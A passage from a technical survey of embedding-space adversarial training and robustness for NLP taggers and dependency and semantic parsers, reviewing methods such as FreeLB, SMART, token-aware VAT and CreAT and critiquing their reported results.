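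### FreeLB and SMART

Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to get more out of each step of projected gradient descent (PGD). Every backward pass in PGD can produce gradients for the model's parameters at almost no extra cost, but PGD uses only those from the final perturbation. FreeLB averages the gradients from all $K$ steps and then updates the parameters once, with learning rate $\lambda$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\lambda}{K} \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \nabla_\theta L(\theta;\, s+\eta_t,\, y)$$

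The first perturbation $\eta_0$ is random, and each later one comes from a PGD step. This is like training on a batch $K$ times as large, with $K$ versions of every sentence. An earlier method, FreeAT, updates the parameters after every step, so each perturbation is based on slightly outdated parameters.

On GLUE, a benchmark of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4. With an ensemble of seven models per task, it raised RoBERTa-large's score from 88.5 to 88.8. In a more controlled comparison on RoBERTa-large, FreeLB's median score over five runs was higher than PGD's on all eight tasks tested, by 0.1 to 1.4 points. These tasks all have one answer per sentence or sentence pair, so none is sequence labelling.

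Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, combined two ways of preventing overfitting in fine-tuning. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta) + \lambda_s \max_{\lVert r \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(p_\theta(s+r),\, p_\theta(s)\big) + \mu\, D\big(p_\theta(s),\, p_{\tilde\theta}(s)\big)$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence added up in both directions. The middle term is a smoothness penalty, essentially the loss of virtual adversarial training (VAT). The last term restrains the updates. It penalises predictions on unaltered text for moving away from those of $\tilde\theta$, a running average of earlier parameters, and involves no perturbation.

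An ablation on BERT-base separates the two parts. The last column averages the five GLUE tasks.

| Training | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | SST | MRPC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 63.5 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 89.0 | 84.2 |
| Restrained updates only | 84.8 | 70.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 86.1 |
| Smoothness penalty only | 85.4 | 71.2 | 91.6 | 92.9 | 91.2 | 86.5 |
| Both | 85.6 | 71.2 | 91.7 | 93.0 | 91.3 | 86.6 |

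Judging by the scores, the smoothness penalty and the restrained updates have mostly overlapping effects, though Jiang and colleagues conclude that they complement each other. The penalty alone gives nearly the whole gain, and the restrained updates alone give about four fifths of it. Most of the gain comes from RTE, which has only 2,500 training examples. These results fit Aghajanyan and colleagues' view that such methods protect what the model learned in pretraining. On MNLI, which has 393,000 examples, the perturbation matters more.

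### Token-aware VAT

Li and Qiu (2021) adapted FreeLB to treat tokens individually and tested the resulting method, token-aware VAT (TAVAT), on entity recognition. Despite its name, TAVAT is a form of AT, because it uses the correct labels to compute the perturbation.

Li and Qiu object to two features of FreeLB. It starts every perturbation at random, although the same word may need a similar perturbation in many sentences. It also limits only the perturbation of the whole sentence, although some tokens matter more than others. Their method works as follows:

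1. Before training, create a table with a small random vector for every item in the vocabulary.
2. For each sentence, look up the starting perturbation $\eta_i$ of every token in this table. Also draw a random perturbation $\delta$ for the sentence as a whole.
3. Run the model on $s + \delta + \eta$ and compute the gradients. Add the parameter gradients to a running average, as in FreeLB.
4. Update each token's perturbation with its own gradient $g_i$ and a scaling factor $n_i$, then shrink the perturbations together if their total length exceeds $\epsilon$:

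$$\eta_i \leftarrow n_i\left(\eta_i + \alpha\, \frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i \rVert_2}\right), \qquad n_i = \frac{\lVert \eta_i \rVert_2}{\max_j \lVert \eta_j \rVert_2}$$

5. Update $\delta$ with an ordinary PGD step.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 $K$ times. Then save each $\eta_i$ in the table and update the model's parameters.

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Dividing $g_i$ by its length gives every token an equal step, so tokens with larger gradients don't move further, although Li and Qiu intend them to. The factor $n_i$ instead favours tokens whose perturbations are already long. Suppose the perturbation for *They* has length 0.05 and the one for *duck* has length 0.10. If both gradients point along the existing perturbations and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the new lengths are $0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.075$ and $1 \times 0.20 = 0.20$. The perturbation for *duck* goes from twice the length of the one for *They* to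 2.7 times its length.

The stored perturbations could also cause problems in tagging, because the table has one entry for *duck*, whether it is a noun or a verb. A perturbation that makes the word look more like a verb raises the loss in *We saw the duck* but probably lowers it in *We saw them duck*, where the method has only a few steps to reverse it.

The table shows Li and Qiu's results for entity recognition with BERT.

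| Training | CoNLL-2003 precision | Recall | F1 | OntoNotes precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 87.8 |
| FreeLB | 94.8 | 95.1 | 94.9 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 88.0 |
| Token-aware VAT | 95.0 | 95.7 | 95.4 | 87.0 | 89.5 | 88.2 |

Token-aware VAT did best on both datasets, while FreeLB did worse than ordinary training on CoNLL-2003. But these are single scores, and the differences are no larger than those between runs of the same LSTM recogniser with different random seeds. The CoNLL-2003 scores probably come from development data, because even the larger version of BERT usually gets only about 92.8 on the test set.

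The comparison with FreeLB is also flawed. Li and Qiu gave both methods the same $\epsilon$, but token-aware VAT applies it to $\eta$ and $\delta$ separately, so their sum can be twice as long as FreeLB's perturbation. Some of the advantage may come from this extra length.

Li and Qiu tested the individual parts of their method only on three GLUE tasks. Replacing the stored perturbations with random ones lowered scores by 0.5 to 1.7 points, and removing the token-level limit lowered them by 1.0 to 2.5. The stored perturbations seem to help mainly through the special markers that BERT places around each input. Storing perturbations only for ordinary tokens gave an average score no better than using random ones. A sentence classifier typically predicts from one of these markers, whereas a tagger predicts from the words, so the benefit may not carry over to tagging.

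### Controlled comparisons on entity recognition

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, offer an explanation for AT's uneven results. They argue that the usual perturbations fool the final classifier but sometimes hardly change the output of the transformer beneath it, so the transformer learns little from them. Their method, CreAT, looks for a perturbation that raises the loss and also changes the transformer's output $h$:

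$$\max_{\lVert \eta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon}\; L(\theta;\, s+\eta,\, y) - \tau \cos\big(h(s),\, h(s+\eta)\big)$$

The weight $\tau$ controls the second aim, and setting it to zero gives ordinary adversarial training. The experiments compared several methods on BERT-base, using the same $\epsilon$ and five runs for each. One task was WNUT-17, a difficult entity recognition dataset of noisy text written by internet users.

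| Training | F1 on WNUT-17 | Reported spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.6 | 0.8 |
| FreeLB | 48.2 | 1.3 |
| SMART | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| AT | 49.7 | 1.2 |
| CreAT | 49.9 | 0.9 |

AT's gain of 1.1 points is not significant on an ordinary t-test, and CreAT's gain of 1.3 is borderline. Plain AT did better than two more elaborate methods, FreeLB and SMART, and almost as well as a third, CreAT. The ranking was very different on other tasks. On HellaSWAG, a test of commonsense reasoning, AT lowered accuracy from 39.4% to 36.0%, while CreAT raised it to 40.5%.

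In *RanAT4BIE*, from September 2025, Chen, Lv and Su also tested FreeLB and SMART on the four biomedical entity recognition datasets where the fast gradient method (FGM) and PGD had done about equally well. The table gives each method's gain in F1 over ordinary training and its computation measured in forward passes, using three perturbation steps for methods that take several.

| Training | BC5-chem | BC5-disease | BC2GM | NCBI-disease | Average gain | Cost per step |
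|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 6 |
| PGD | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 12 |
| FreeLB | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 1.07 | 0.42 | 12 |
| SMART | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 1.07 | 0.35 | 12 |

No method lowered F1 on any of the four datasets, which makes this the most consistent evidence that AT helps transformer taggers. The paper reports only one score per setting, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain, but FreeLB and SMART showed no large advantage over FGM. This version of SMART uses only the smoothness penalty, without the restrained updates.

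The largest gain in the paper, 3.89 points, comes from CHEMPROT, where the model classifies the relation between a chemical and a protein rather than tagging text. That figure is doubtful because FreeLB scores 81.13 on CHEMPROT in one of the paper's tables and 79.25 in another.

### Training only a few parameters

*Small Data, Big Noise*, from June 2026, combines AT with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of parameters and freezes the rest. The best-known version, LoRA, leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and learns a correction to it:

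$$W = W_0 + AB$$

$A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices that together contain far fewer numbers than $W_0$. Freezing also prevents training from lengthening the embeddings, which would make the perturbation relatively smaller.

After three epochs of ordinary training, the method perturbs the embeddings with the fast gradient sign method and trains only on the perturbed loss. The tasks include classifying sentences and whole texts, identifying the relation between two words, and answering questions, but none is sequence labelling. The table shows accuracy on unaltered text for BERT-base with LoRA, averaged over five runs, and the share of errors that adversarial training removed.

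| Training data used | Banking77, ordinary | AT | Errors removed | IMDB, ordinary | AT | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91.56 | 91.77 | 2.5% | 88.30 | 88.89 | 5.0% |
| 50% | 89.05 | 89.92 | 7.9% | 87.52 | 87.98 | 3.7% |
| 20% | 82.47 | 84.81 | 13.3% | 86.21 | 86.56 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 66.42 | 72.86 | 19.2% | 85.46 | 86.00 | 3.7% |
| 5% | 36.29 | 43.30 | 11.0% | 84.63 | 85.22 | 3.8% |

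On Banking77, AT helped much more when data were scarce. On IMDB, the gain hardly depended on the amount of data, perhaps because the classifier already did well with 5% of the reviews. As with LSTM taggers, a lack of data alone doesn't make AT more useful. AT seems to help most when the model has learned part of the task but still makes many errors.

The paper also compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, using a version of DeBERTa and a small part of Banking77. AT raised accuracy by 23.6 points with LoRA but by only 1.3 points with full fine-tuning. The paper suggests that a model with few trainable parameters cannot overfit the perturbed examples as easily. The comparison lists only the gains, not the starting accuracies, so LoRA's larger gain could also be due to a much weaker baseline. Most transformer taggers in this section use full fine-tuning, so one shouldn't expect gains like LoRA's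 from them.

A language model can also tag a sentence by writing out its entities as text. Embedding perturbation may not help with this, since it has had mixed results on question answering, which also requires the model to generate text. With 200 training examples from SQuAD, FreeLB lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 58.92% to 57.00% for LLaMA-3.2-1B and from 58.00% to 53.92% for Qwen-2.5-7B. On TweetQA, which asks questions about tweets, it raised LLaMA-2-7B's F1 from 68.09 to 76.57. The paper found its own embedding perturbations less effective for generation than for classification, and used another language model to rewrite the training text instead.

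### Training cost

Chen, Lv and Su include a separate pass over the clean text when they count the computation FreeLB needs. The original algorithm by Zhu and colleagues has no such pass, so training with three steps takes only three times as much computation as ordinary training.

Perturbing only half of the batches worked about as well with PGD, FreeLB and SMART as it did with FGM. Chen, Lv and Su report a saving of up to 50%, but the saving is 37.5% with three steps and approaches 50% only as the number of steps increases.

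The measured overhead can be lower than expected from these counts. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, AT increased the time per batch by 27% to 40%, depending on the parameter-efficient fine-tuning method. With LoRA, a batch of 32 sentences took 163 milliseconds instead of 116. Peak memory rose from 68.6 to 68.7 GiB.

Tuning adds work, because a poorly tuned AT model can be less accurate than one trained without AT. On Banking77 with 10% of the data, limiting the change in each coordinate to 0.0001 gave an accuracy of 72.86%. Accuracy fell to 63.03%, below ordinary training, with a limit of 0.001, and to 4.41% with a limit of 0.01. Wu and colleagues found that FreeLB's accuracy on HellaSWAG ranged from 36.6% to 39.8% depending on the step size.

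### Gains over weak and strong baselines

A stronger tagger makes fewer errors, so adversarial training (AT) has less to correct. The table compares entity recognisers by the share of errors that AT removed. The biomedical row averages the four datasets in *RanAT4BIE*.

| Model and method | Dataset | Ordinary F1 | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, FGM | CoNLL-2003 | 91.22 | 0.34 | 3.9% |
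| LSTM with ELMo vectors, FGM | CoNLL-2003 | 92.40 | 0.35 | 4.6% |
| BERT, FreeLB | CoNLL-2003 | 95.2 | −0.3 | −6% |
| BERT, token-aware VAT | CoNLL-2003 | 95.2 | 0.2 | 4% |
| BERT, FreeLB | OntoNotes | 87.8 | 0.2 | 2% |
| BERT, token-aware VAT | OntoNotes | 87.8 | 0.4 | 3% |
| BERT, AT | WNUT-17 | 48.6 | 1.1 | 2% |
| PubMedBERT, FGM | Four biomedical sets | 87.82 | 0.44 | 3.6% |

Apart from FreeLB's loss on CoNLL-2003, the shares for transformers are between 2% and 4%, at the lower end of the range for LSTM taggers. AT's benefit may have shrunk a little, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

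On GLUE, researchers applied the same method to a weaker and a stronger model, which allows a closer comparison. FreeLB's gain fell from 1.1 points with BERT-base to 0.3 with RoBERTa-large, or from about 5% to 3% of the distance to a perfect score. SMART showed the opposite pattern on MNLI, where it removed 7% of BERT-base's errors and 9% of RoBERTa-large's. A stronger baseline therefore doesn't always make adversarial training less effective.

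Choosing a better pretrained model usually helps a tagger more than AT does. The *DeBERTa* paper gives CoNLL-2003 scores of 92.8 for BERT-large, 93.4 for RoBERTa-large and 93.8 for DeBERTa-large, all without AT. On BC5-chem, replacing BERT with PubMedBERT raised F1 by 4.08 points, almost 15 times FGM's gain. On NCBI-disease, BioBERT, another biomedical model, scored 89.13 with ordinary training, higher than PubMedBERT's score with any form of AT that Chen, Lv and Su tried.

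## Effects on dependency and semantic parsers

Adversarial training (AT) can be applied to a dependency parser in almost the same way as to a tagger, but there is much less evidence that it helps parsers. Most studies of parsers either measure the effect of perturbed embeddings indirectly or train on altered sentences instead. In the main direct comparison of the two approaches, on parsers that translate questions into a formal language, training on altered sentences worked better for robustness.

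### The loss of a graph-based parser

A graph-based parser scores every possible link between two words. Dozat and Manning (2016), in *Deep Biaffine Attention for Neural Dependency Parsing*, introduced the design that most later studies attack. A BiLSTM reads the embeddings of the words and their part-of-speech tags. The parser then computes two vectors for each word, $d_i$ for its role as a dependent and $h_i$ for its role as a head. The score for word $j$ as the head of word $i$ is

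$$s_{ij} = h_j^\top U d_i + u^\top h_j$$

where $U$ and $u$ are learned. The first term measures how well the two words fit together, and the second how likely word $j$ is to have any dependents. A softmax turns the scores into a probability for each candidate head, including the artificial root at position 0:

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp s_{ij}}{\sum_{k=0}^{n} \exp s_{ik}}$$

A second classifier predicts the relation between a word and its head. If $y_i$ is the correct head of word $i$ and $\ell_i$ the correct relation, the loss given in *Rethinking Self-Attention* (2019), added up over the sentence, is

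$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\log P(y_i \mid i) + \log P(\ell_i \mid i, y_i)\right]$$

Suppose the parser reads *Mark Watney visited Mars* and gives *visited* a probability of 0.7 as the head of *Mars* and "object" a probability of 0.8 as the relation. Then *Mars* contributes $-\log 0.7 - \log 0.8 = 0.58$ to the loss.

The derivative with respect to an arc score has the same form as the error signal in a tagger:

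$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = P(j \mid i) - \mathbb{1}[j = y_i]$$

The gradient of the loss is −0.3 for the score of *visited* as the head of *Mars*, and the gradients for the wrong candidates sum to +0.3. Backpropagation passes these gradients, and those from the relations, back to the word embeddings. The fast gradient method (FGM) then perturbs the embeddings as it does for a tagger, and the perturbed sentence keeps the same heads and relations as its labels.

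This loss does not require the chosen heads to form a tree. Zhang, Cheng and Lapata (2016), in *Dependency Parsing as Head Selection*, found that a parser trained to choose each head independently still produced trees for 95% of sentences in an English development set and 87% in a Chinese one. A spanning-tree algorithm corrects the rest when the parser is used. Training does not use this algorithm, so the gradient does not have to pass through it.

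Virtual adversarial training (VAT) is also simpler when a parser makes an independent choice for each word. The divergence between two parses is then the sum of the divergences for the individual words, so the parser doesn't need SeqVAT's list of the most probable outputs. Clark and colleagues trained such a parser with VAT, but they also used unlabelled text, so the perturbation may not account for all of the parser's small gain in accuracy.

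Dozat and Manning's parser leaves limited room for another regulariser to help. During training, it already drops a third of the words and a third of the tags at the input and applies dropout in its later layers.

### How one word affects distant arcs

Shifting a word's vector in a tagger without a BiLSTM or CRF would affect only that word's tag, but in a parser it would affect other words even without a BiLSTM, because every word is a candidate head for all the others. In a 20-word sentence, each word takes part in 39 arc scores, 20 as a dependent and 19 as a possible head.

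Raising the score of one candidate head lowers the probability of the others. Suppose only *visited* and *Watney* are plausible heads for *Mars*, with scores of 2 and 1, so *visited* has a probability of 73%. If perturbing the vector for *Watney* raises its score to 2.5, the probability of *visited* falls to 38% and the parser chooses the wrong head for *Mars*, even though the vectors for *Mars* and *visited* are unchanged.

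The BiLSTM adds a second path. Dozat and Manning point out that its output for a word has to help identify the word's head, its dependents and their relations, and also pass on information that other words need. A shift in one vector can therefore change the representation of every word in the sentence. The spanning-tree algorithm can spread an error further, because it breaks a cycle by replacing one of the cycle's arcs.

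In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Neural Network-based Dependency Parsing Models*, Zheng, Zeng and colleagues (2020) replaced *stock* with *exchange* in the sentence *The link between the futures and stock markets ripped apart*. Dozat and Manning's parser then got four heads wrong, although the correct tree had not changed.

They also changed up to three words in one phrase and looked for new errors inside another. When at least one word separated the phrases, the attack succeeded in 28.7% of sentences for a parser that reads only words and in 15.8% for one that also reads tags. These are worst-case rates, because the attack could use any word in the vocabulary and needed only one vulnerable pair of phrases per sentence, but they confirm that errors can spread between separate parts of a tree.

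### Better tags as input to a parser

AT can also help a parser indirectly, by improving the tags it receives. Yasunaga and colleagues tested this with three publicly available, already trained parsers, changing only the source of the tags.

| Parser | Score | Baseline tagger | AT tagger | Correct tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Parser, English | UAS | 91.53 | 91.57 | 92.07 |
| | LAS | 89.30 | 89.35 | 90.63 |
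| Parsey McParseface, English | UAS | 91.68 | 91.73 | 91.98 |
| | LAS | 87.92 | 87.97 | 88.60 |
| Parsey Universal, French | UAS | 84.85 | 85.01 | 85.05 |
| | LAS | 80.36 | 80.55 | 80.75 |

All six scores rose, but the English ones rose by only 0.04 or 0.05 points. With the Stanford Parser, the AT tagger closed 7% of the UAS gap between the baseline tagger's tags and correct tags.

In French, AT closed 80% of the gap between parsing with the baseline's tags and parsing with correct tags, but this gain amounts to only a few words. On the 7,210 tokens of the French test set, the AT tagger made about 11 fewer errors than the baseline, and the parser found about 12 more correct heads. Correcting all of the baseline's roughly 250 tagging errors gave only about 14 more correct heads than the baseline's tags did. Either AT happened to fix almost exactly the tags that mattered for parsing, or much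 of the French gain is luck. Yasunaga and colleagues report no significance tests for the parsing scores.

The indirect route also matters less for newer parsers because they depend less on tags. When Dozat and Manning removed the tags from their parser, its English UAS hardly changed (95.75 with tags and 95.77 without), but its LAS fell from 94.22 to 93.91.

Tags can make parsers less accurate on misspelt text. In *Another Dead End for Morphological Tags?*, Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares (2023) added typing errors to test sentences from 14 treebanks in different languages. The table gives the average LAS of a graph-based parser with and without universal part-of-speech tags.

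| Tags given to the parser | No misspellings | All content words misspelt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.35 | 70.59 |
| Predicted from the same text | 77.44 | 59.23 |
| Predicted from the text before misspelling | 77.44 | 72.45 |

The misspellings lowered the tagger's accuracy from 89.76% to 77.30%, and the tagger's mistakes made the parser less accurate, since it had been trained on correct tags. Tags predicted from the clean text would have helped, so a tagger that stayed accurate on misspelt text could make a parser more robust. An adversarially trained tagger would be useful for this only if its small gain on clean text came with much better accuracy on misspelt text.

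### Syntax in fine-tuned BERT

AT can also affect how much syntactic information remains in a pretrained model's output after training on another task. *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?* (Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang, 2021) fine-tuned BERT on four text classification datasets, with and without embedding perturbations found by 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), then trained a simple linear parser on the output of each model. The parser scored 79.29 on BERT's output before fine-tuning.

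| Fine-tuning task | Ordinary | AT | Share of the decline avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (topics) | 74.85 | 76.39 | 35% |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 72.73 | 74.78 | 31% |
| AG News (topics) | 69.74 | 73.97 | 44% |
| MR (film reviews) | 66.59 | 74.19 | 60% |

Fine-tuning for classification lowered the parsing score in every case, and AT prevented between a third and three fifths of the decline. Part-of-speech tagging showed the same pattern. According to the paper, ordinary fine-tuning lets a few words dominate the representation of a sentence, such as words of praise in a film review, whereas AT limits the influence of any single word.

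When the researchers shuffled the words of the SUBJ sentences, accuracy fell from 96.76% to 81.21% with ordinary fine-tuning and from 96.47% to 72.62% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained model seems to rely more on word order.

The comparison somewhat favours AT, because the researchers chose the perturbation size using a test of grammatical knowledge. They also fine-tuned each model only once. The result supports the view that AT protects what a model learned in pretraining, but it doesn't show that AT would improve a model fine-tuned on parse trees, since that training already rewards knowledge of syntax.

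### Semantic parsers

A semantic parser translates a sentence into a logical form, a formal expression that a computer can run as a database query. For a question about the major rivers in Ohio, the logical form selects everything that is a river, is major and is located in Ohio. The parser produces this expression step by step, and the loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the correct steps. FGM and PGD can use the gradient of this loss with respect to the word embeddings, as they do in a tagger.

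Huang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers*, compared FGM and PGD with training on rephrased sentences. They used three parsers:

- Seq2Seq, a standard translation model
- Coarse2Fine, which first drafts an outline of the logical form
- TranX, which uses a grammar to rule out invalid output

The three datasets were GeoQuery (geography), ATIS (flights) and JOBS (job listings).

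To test robustness, they altered the questions in six ways that should preserve the meaning. They inserted, deleted or replaced function words, replaced other words, reordered the sentence, or translated it into another language and back. Crowd workers checked the last three kinds of change, which are the most likely to alter the meaning. The parsers often failed on these questions. When *main* replaced *major* in the question about Ohio, all three parsers left out the condition that the rivers be major. On reordered GeoQuery questions, Seq2Seq's accuracy fell from 90.07% to 29.78%.

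To test augmentation as a defence, Huang and colleagues applied the same six operations to a random 20% of the training questions. They report that all three parsers benefited significantly, but they plot full results only for Coarse2Fine, whose robustness always improved. FGM and PGD, by contrast, "hardly work except on JOBS", measured by accuracy on the altered questions.

Augmentation had an advantage because it prepared the parsers for exactly the kinds of changes in the test. But FGM and PGD are also basically limited here because they keep every word in its place and shift its vector only slightly, which has little in common with reordering or retranslating a question.

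On unaltered questions, the results were mixed.

| Dataset | Parser | Ordinary | FGM | PGD | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JOBS | Seq2Seq | 87.14 | 87.31 | 82.84 | 87.74 |
| JOBS | Coarse2Fine | 83.57 | 86.12 | 86.18 | 86.16 |
| JOBS | TranX | 87.14 | 91.34 | 92.93 | 88.57 |
| GeoQuery | Seq2Seq | 83.92 | 83.89 | 84.56 | 82.89 |
| GeoQuery | Coarse2Fine | 86.78 | 86.35 | 86.35 | 86.73 |
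| GeoQuery | TranX | 86.07 | 84.01 | 84.01 | 87.11 |
| ATIS | Seq2Seq | 73.88 | 81.00 | 79.96 | 74.75 |
| ATIS | Coarse2Fine | 86.16 | 79.81 | 79.94 | 80.18 |
| ATIS | TranX | 79.91 | 81.72 | 81.52 | 80.60 |

FGM and PGD each raised accuracy in five of the nine cases. The average gain was 0.8 points for FGM and 0.4 for PGD, but individual changes were far larger than any seen in taggers. On ATIS, FGM raised Seq2Seq by 7.12 points and lowered Coarse2Fine by 6.35.

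These swings are hard to interpret. They amount to about 32 questions gained and 28 lost out of the 448 in the ATIS test set. Augmentation also lowered Coarse2Fine's ATIS score by six points, so the decline may have more to do with how the parser was retrained than with perturbed embeddings. The scores may also not be comparable. The scores for ordinary training correspond to whole numbers of questions (331 and 386 out of 448), but the FGM scores of 81.00% and 79.81% do not, which suggests that they are averages over several runs or come from a different set of questions. The paper doesn't explain this or state the perturbation size.

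Later work on parsers that translate questions into the database language SQL has focused on other defences. *Solid-SQL* (2024) lists added synonyms, adversarial examples, specialised training frameworks and new ways of encoding the input. It notes that large language models also lose accuracy on altered questions.

### Training dependency parsers on altered sentences

Zheng and colleagues' main attack changes up to 15% of the words in a sentence. It uses BERT to generate replacements that fit the context, and each must have the same part of speech as the original word. The attack leaves pronouns, articles, conjunctions and some other word classes unchanged.

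The stronger version, called a white-box attack because it has access to the parser's parameters, uses the gradient with respect to the embeddings. Let $F$ be the sum, over all words, of the margin by which the correct head's score beats the best wrong one, with a floor that stops the attack from pursuing arcs that are already clearly wrong. The attack picks the word $i$ for which $F$ has the largest gradient and replaces it with

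$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \in C_i} \left\lVert v_w - \left(v_i - \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_{v_i} F}{\lVert \nabla_{v_i} F \rVert_2}\right) \right\rVert_2$$

where $C_i$ is the set of permitted replacements and $\alpha$ the step size. The attack therefore takes a step much like FGM's and then chooses the permitted word closest to where it lands.

Word substitutions harmed the output of the parser that reads only words on 77% of sentences, with 2.4 words changed on average. They harmed the output of the parser that also reads tags on 69%. However, human judges found that only 80% of a sample of altered sentences kept their original structure, so some of the apparent errors may have been correct parses.

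To defend the parser, Zheng and colleagues added altered copies of half the training sentences to the original training set. The table gives UAS for the words-only parser. The black-box attack queries the parser without access to its parameters.

| Training | Unaltered text | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.52 | 88.69 | 80.35 |
| With black-box examples | 95.59 | 90.03 | 80.82 |
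| With white-box examples | 95.16 | 89.98 | 88.87 |

Training on white-box examples removed 43% of the errors under the white-box attack but lowered the score on unaltered text by 0.36 points. Training on black-box examples gave almost no protection against the white-box attack. So training on one kind of word substitution may not protect against another.

Wang, Che and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Closer Look into the Robustness of Neural Dependency Parsers* that many of Zheng and colleagues' altered sentences are poor English. In one, *Air Force* became *Air America*. Wang and colleagues drew their own replacements from four sources and filtered them by part of speech, similarity to the original word, grammar and fluency. Judges preferred the new sentences for fluency in 80% of cases, and 85% of the new sentences kept their structure, compared with the 75% that Zheng and colleagues had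 reported for their black-box attack.

With only the part-of-speech filter, the attack on the parser succeeded on 89% of sentences, but with all four filters it succeeded on 44%. A figure such as 77% therefore depends heavily on which substitutions one accepts as fair.

Wang and colleagues then altered the whole training set and retrained parsers with four types of word vector. The table gives results for Dozat and Manning's parser. The last column shows how often sentences designed to fool one parser fooled another that differed only in its random seed.

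| Word vectors | LAS on unaltered text, before → after | Attack success, before → after | Success against another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 93.49 → 93.45 | 55.3% → 38.5% | 45.0% |
| ELMo | 94.51 → 94.37 | 47.5% → 33.2% | 36.3% |
| ELECTRA | 95.38 → 95.23 | 50.6% → 33.4% | 34.8% |
| RoBERTa | 95.41 → 95.30 | 46.1% → 29.5% | 39.8% |

Retraining lowered the attack's success rate by 14 to 17 points and hardly affected accuracy on unaltered text. But it is unclear from the paper whether the researchers ran a new attack on the retrained parsers or reused the old altered sentences. If they reused them, the last column is the fairer baseline, and the benefit almost disappears for ELMo and ELECTRA but is still 6.5 points for GloVe and 10.3 for RoBERTa.

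Han and colleagues rewrote entire sentences with a neural generator instead of replacing single words. They added 2,000 of these sentences to the training data, labelled with parse trees on which two other parsers agreed. UAS on unaltered text rose from 95.42 to 95.63. Adding the same number of ordinary newspaper sentences, labelled by the same two parsers, raised it to at most 95.51, so having more data may explain up to two fifths of the gain. Over five runs, the advantage of the rewritten sentences was statistically significant.

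The gain in robustness was much less convincing. In a sample of 50 rewritten sentences that people checked, the share of words with a wrong head fell from 18.3% to 17.0%, and the share of sentences with an error fell from 72% to 70%. The second drop is a difference of one sentence, yet the paper reports p-values below $10^{-19}$ for both.

None of these three studies trained a dependency parser on perturbed embeddings for comparison. Han and colleagues came closest, with a baseline that takes one gradient step in the embedding space and then substitutes the nearest real word. Training on the resulting sentences gave a UAS of 95.54, but the parser learned from real words rather than the shifted vectors.

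Shifted vectors may not protect a parser as well. Wang and colleagues found that many harmful replacements were words absent from the parser's training data. Excluding these words lowered the attack's success rate against the GloVe parser from 55.3% to 45.5%. Training on altered sentences adds new words to the parser's training data, whereas small perturbations stay close to the words already there.

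## Robustness of taggers to changed text

Most results so far concern accuracy on clean text. There is little direct evidence on whether embedding-space adversarial training (AT) also protects a tagger when its text changes. Several studies have tested taggers on misspellings, scanning errors or substituted words, and most also tried a defence, but none of the main studies tried embedding perturbation. The best evidence that it could help comes from text classification.

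### Four meanings of robustness

"Robustness" can refer to at least four abilities of a tagger. The table illustrates them with an entity recogniser applied to the sentence *Mark Watney visited Mars*.

| What the recogniser has to cope with | Example | What changes at the input |
|---|---|---|
| Small vector shifts | *Mark Watney visited Mars* | Every vector moves slightly |
| Rare or unseen words | *Watney* never occurs in the training data | Nothing, but training never adjusted one of the vectors |
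| Misspellings and scanning errors | *Mark Watney visited Mar5* | The vector for an unknown word replaces one vector |
| Deliberate word substitution | *Mark Watney explored Mars* | The vector for another real word replaces one vector |

The correct labels are the same in every row: *Mark Watney* is a person and the last word is a location.

The four abilities also need different measurements. Let $A(x,y)$ be the tagger's accuracy on an input $x$ with correct labels $y$. For one sentence, robustness to vector shifts, misspellings and substitutions is, in that order,

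$$\min_{\lVert \eta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} A(s+\eta,\, y), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x \sim \Gamma(x)}\left[A(\tilde x,\, y)\right], \qquad \min_{\tilde x \in B(x)} A(\tilde x,\, \tilde y)$$

Here $\Gamma(x)$ is the distribution of errors that a typist or scanner makes, $B(x)$ is the set of sentences an attacker may produce, and $\tilde y$ contains the correct labels of the altered sentence. Robustness to misspellings is measured as an average, and robustness to shifts and substitutions as a worst case. Accuracy on unseen words is ordinary accuracy on part of the test set.

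Suppose the recogniser uses normalised word vectors with 100 dimensions and is robust in the first sense for a perturbation scale $\alpha$ of 0.01. The sentence has five tokens with the full stop, so $D = 500$ and the recogniser gives the right labels for every shift of length up to 0.22. *Mar5* is not in its vocabulary and gets the vector for unknown words. If that vector is unrelated to the one for *Mars*, the two are about 14 apart, or 63 times the limit. *Explored* is probably closer to *visited*, but may still be far outside the region. Stability within 0.22 therefore doesn't determine how the recogniser labels the sentence after either change.

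A tagger can also be stable but wrong. If the recogniser has never seen *Watney*, it may label the word O in the original sentence and in every slightly shifted version, missing half the name each time. This may partly explain why Yasunaga and colleagues found gains for rare words but not for unseen ones.

The other abilities are also separate. Training on misspellings may teach the recogniser to treat *Mar5* like *Mars*, but it won't necessarily help with *explored*, which is spelt correctly.

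### Misspelt and badly scanned text

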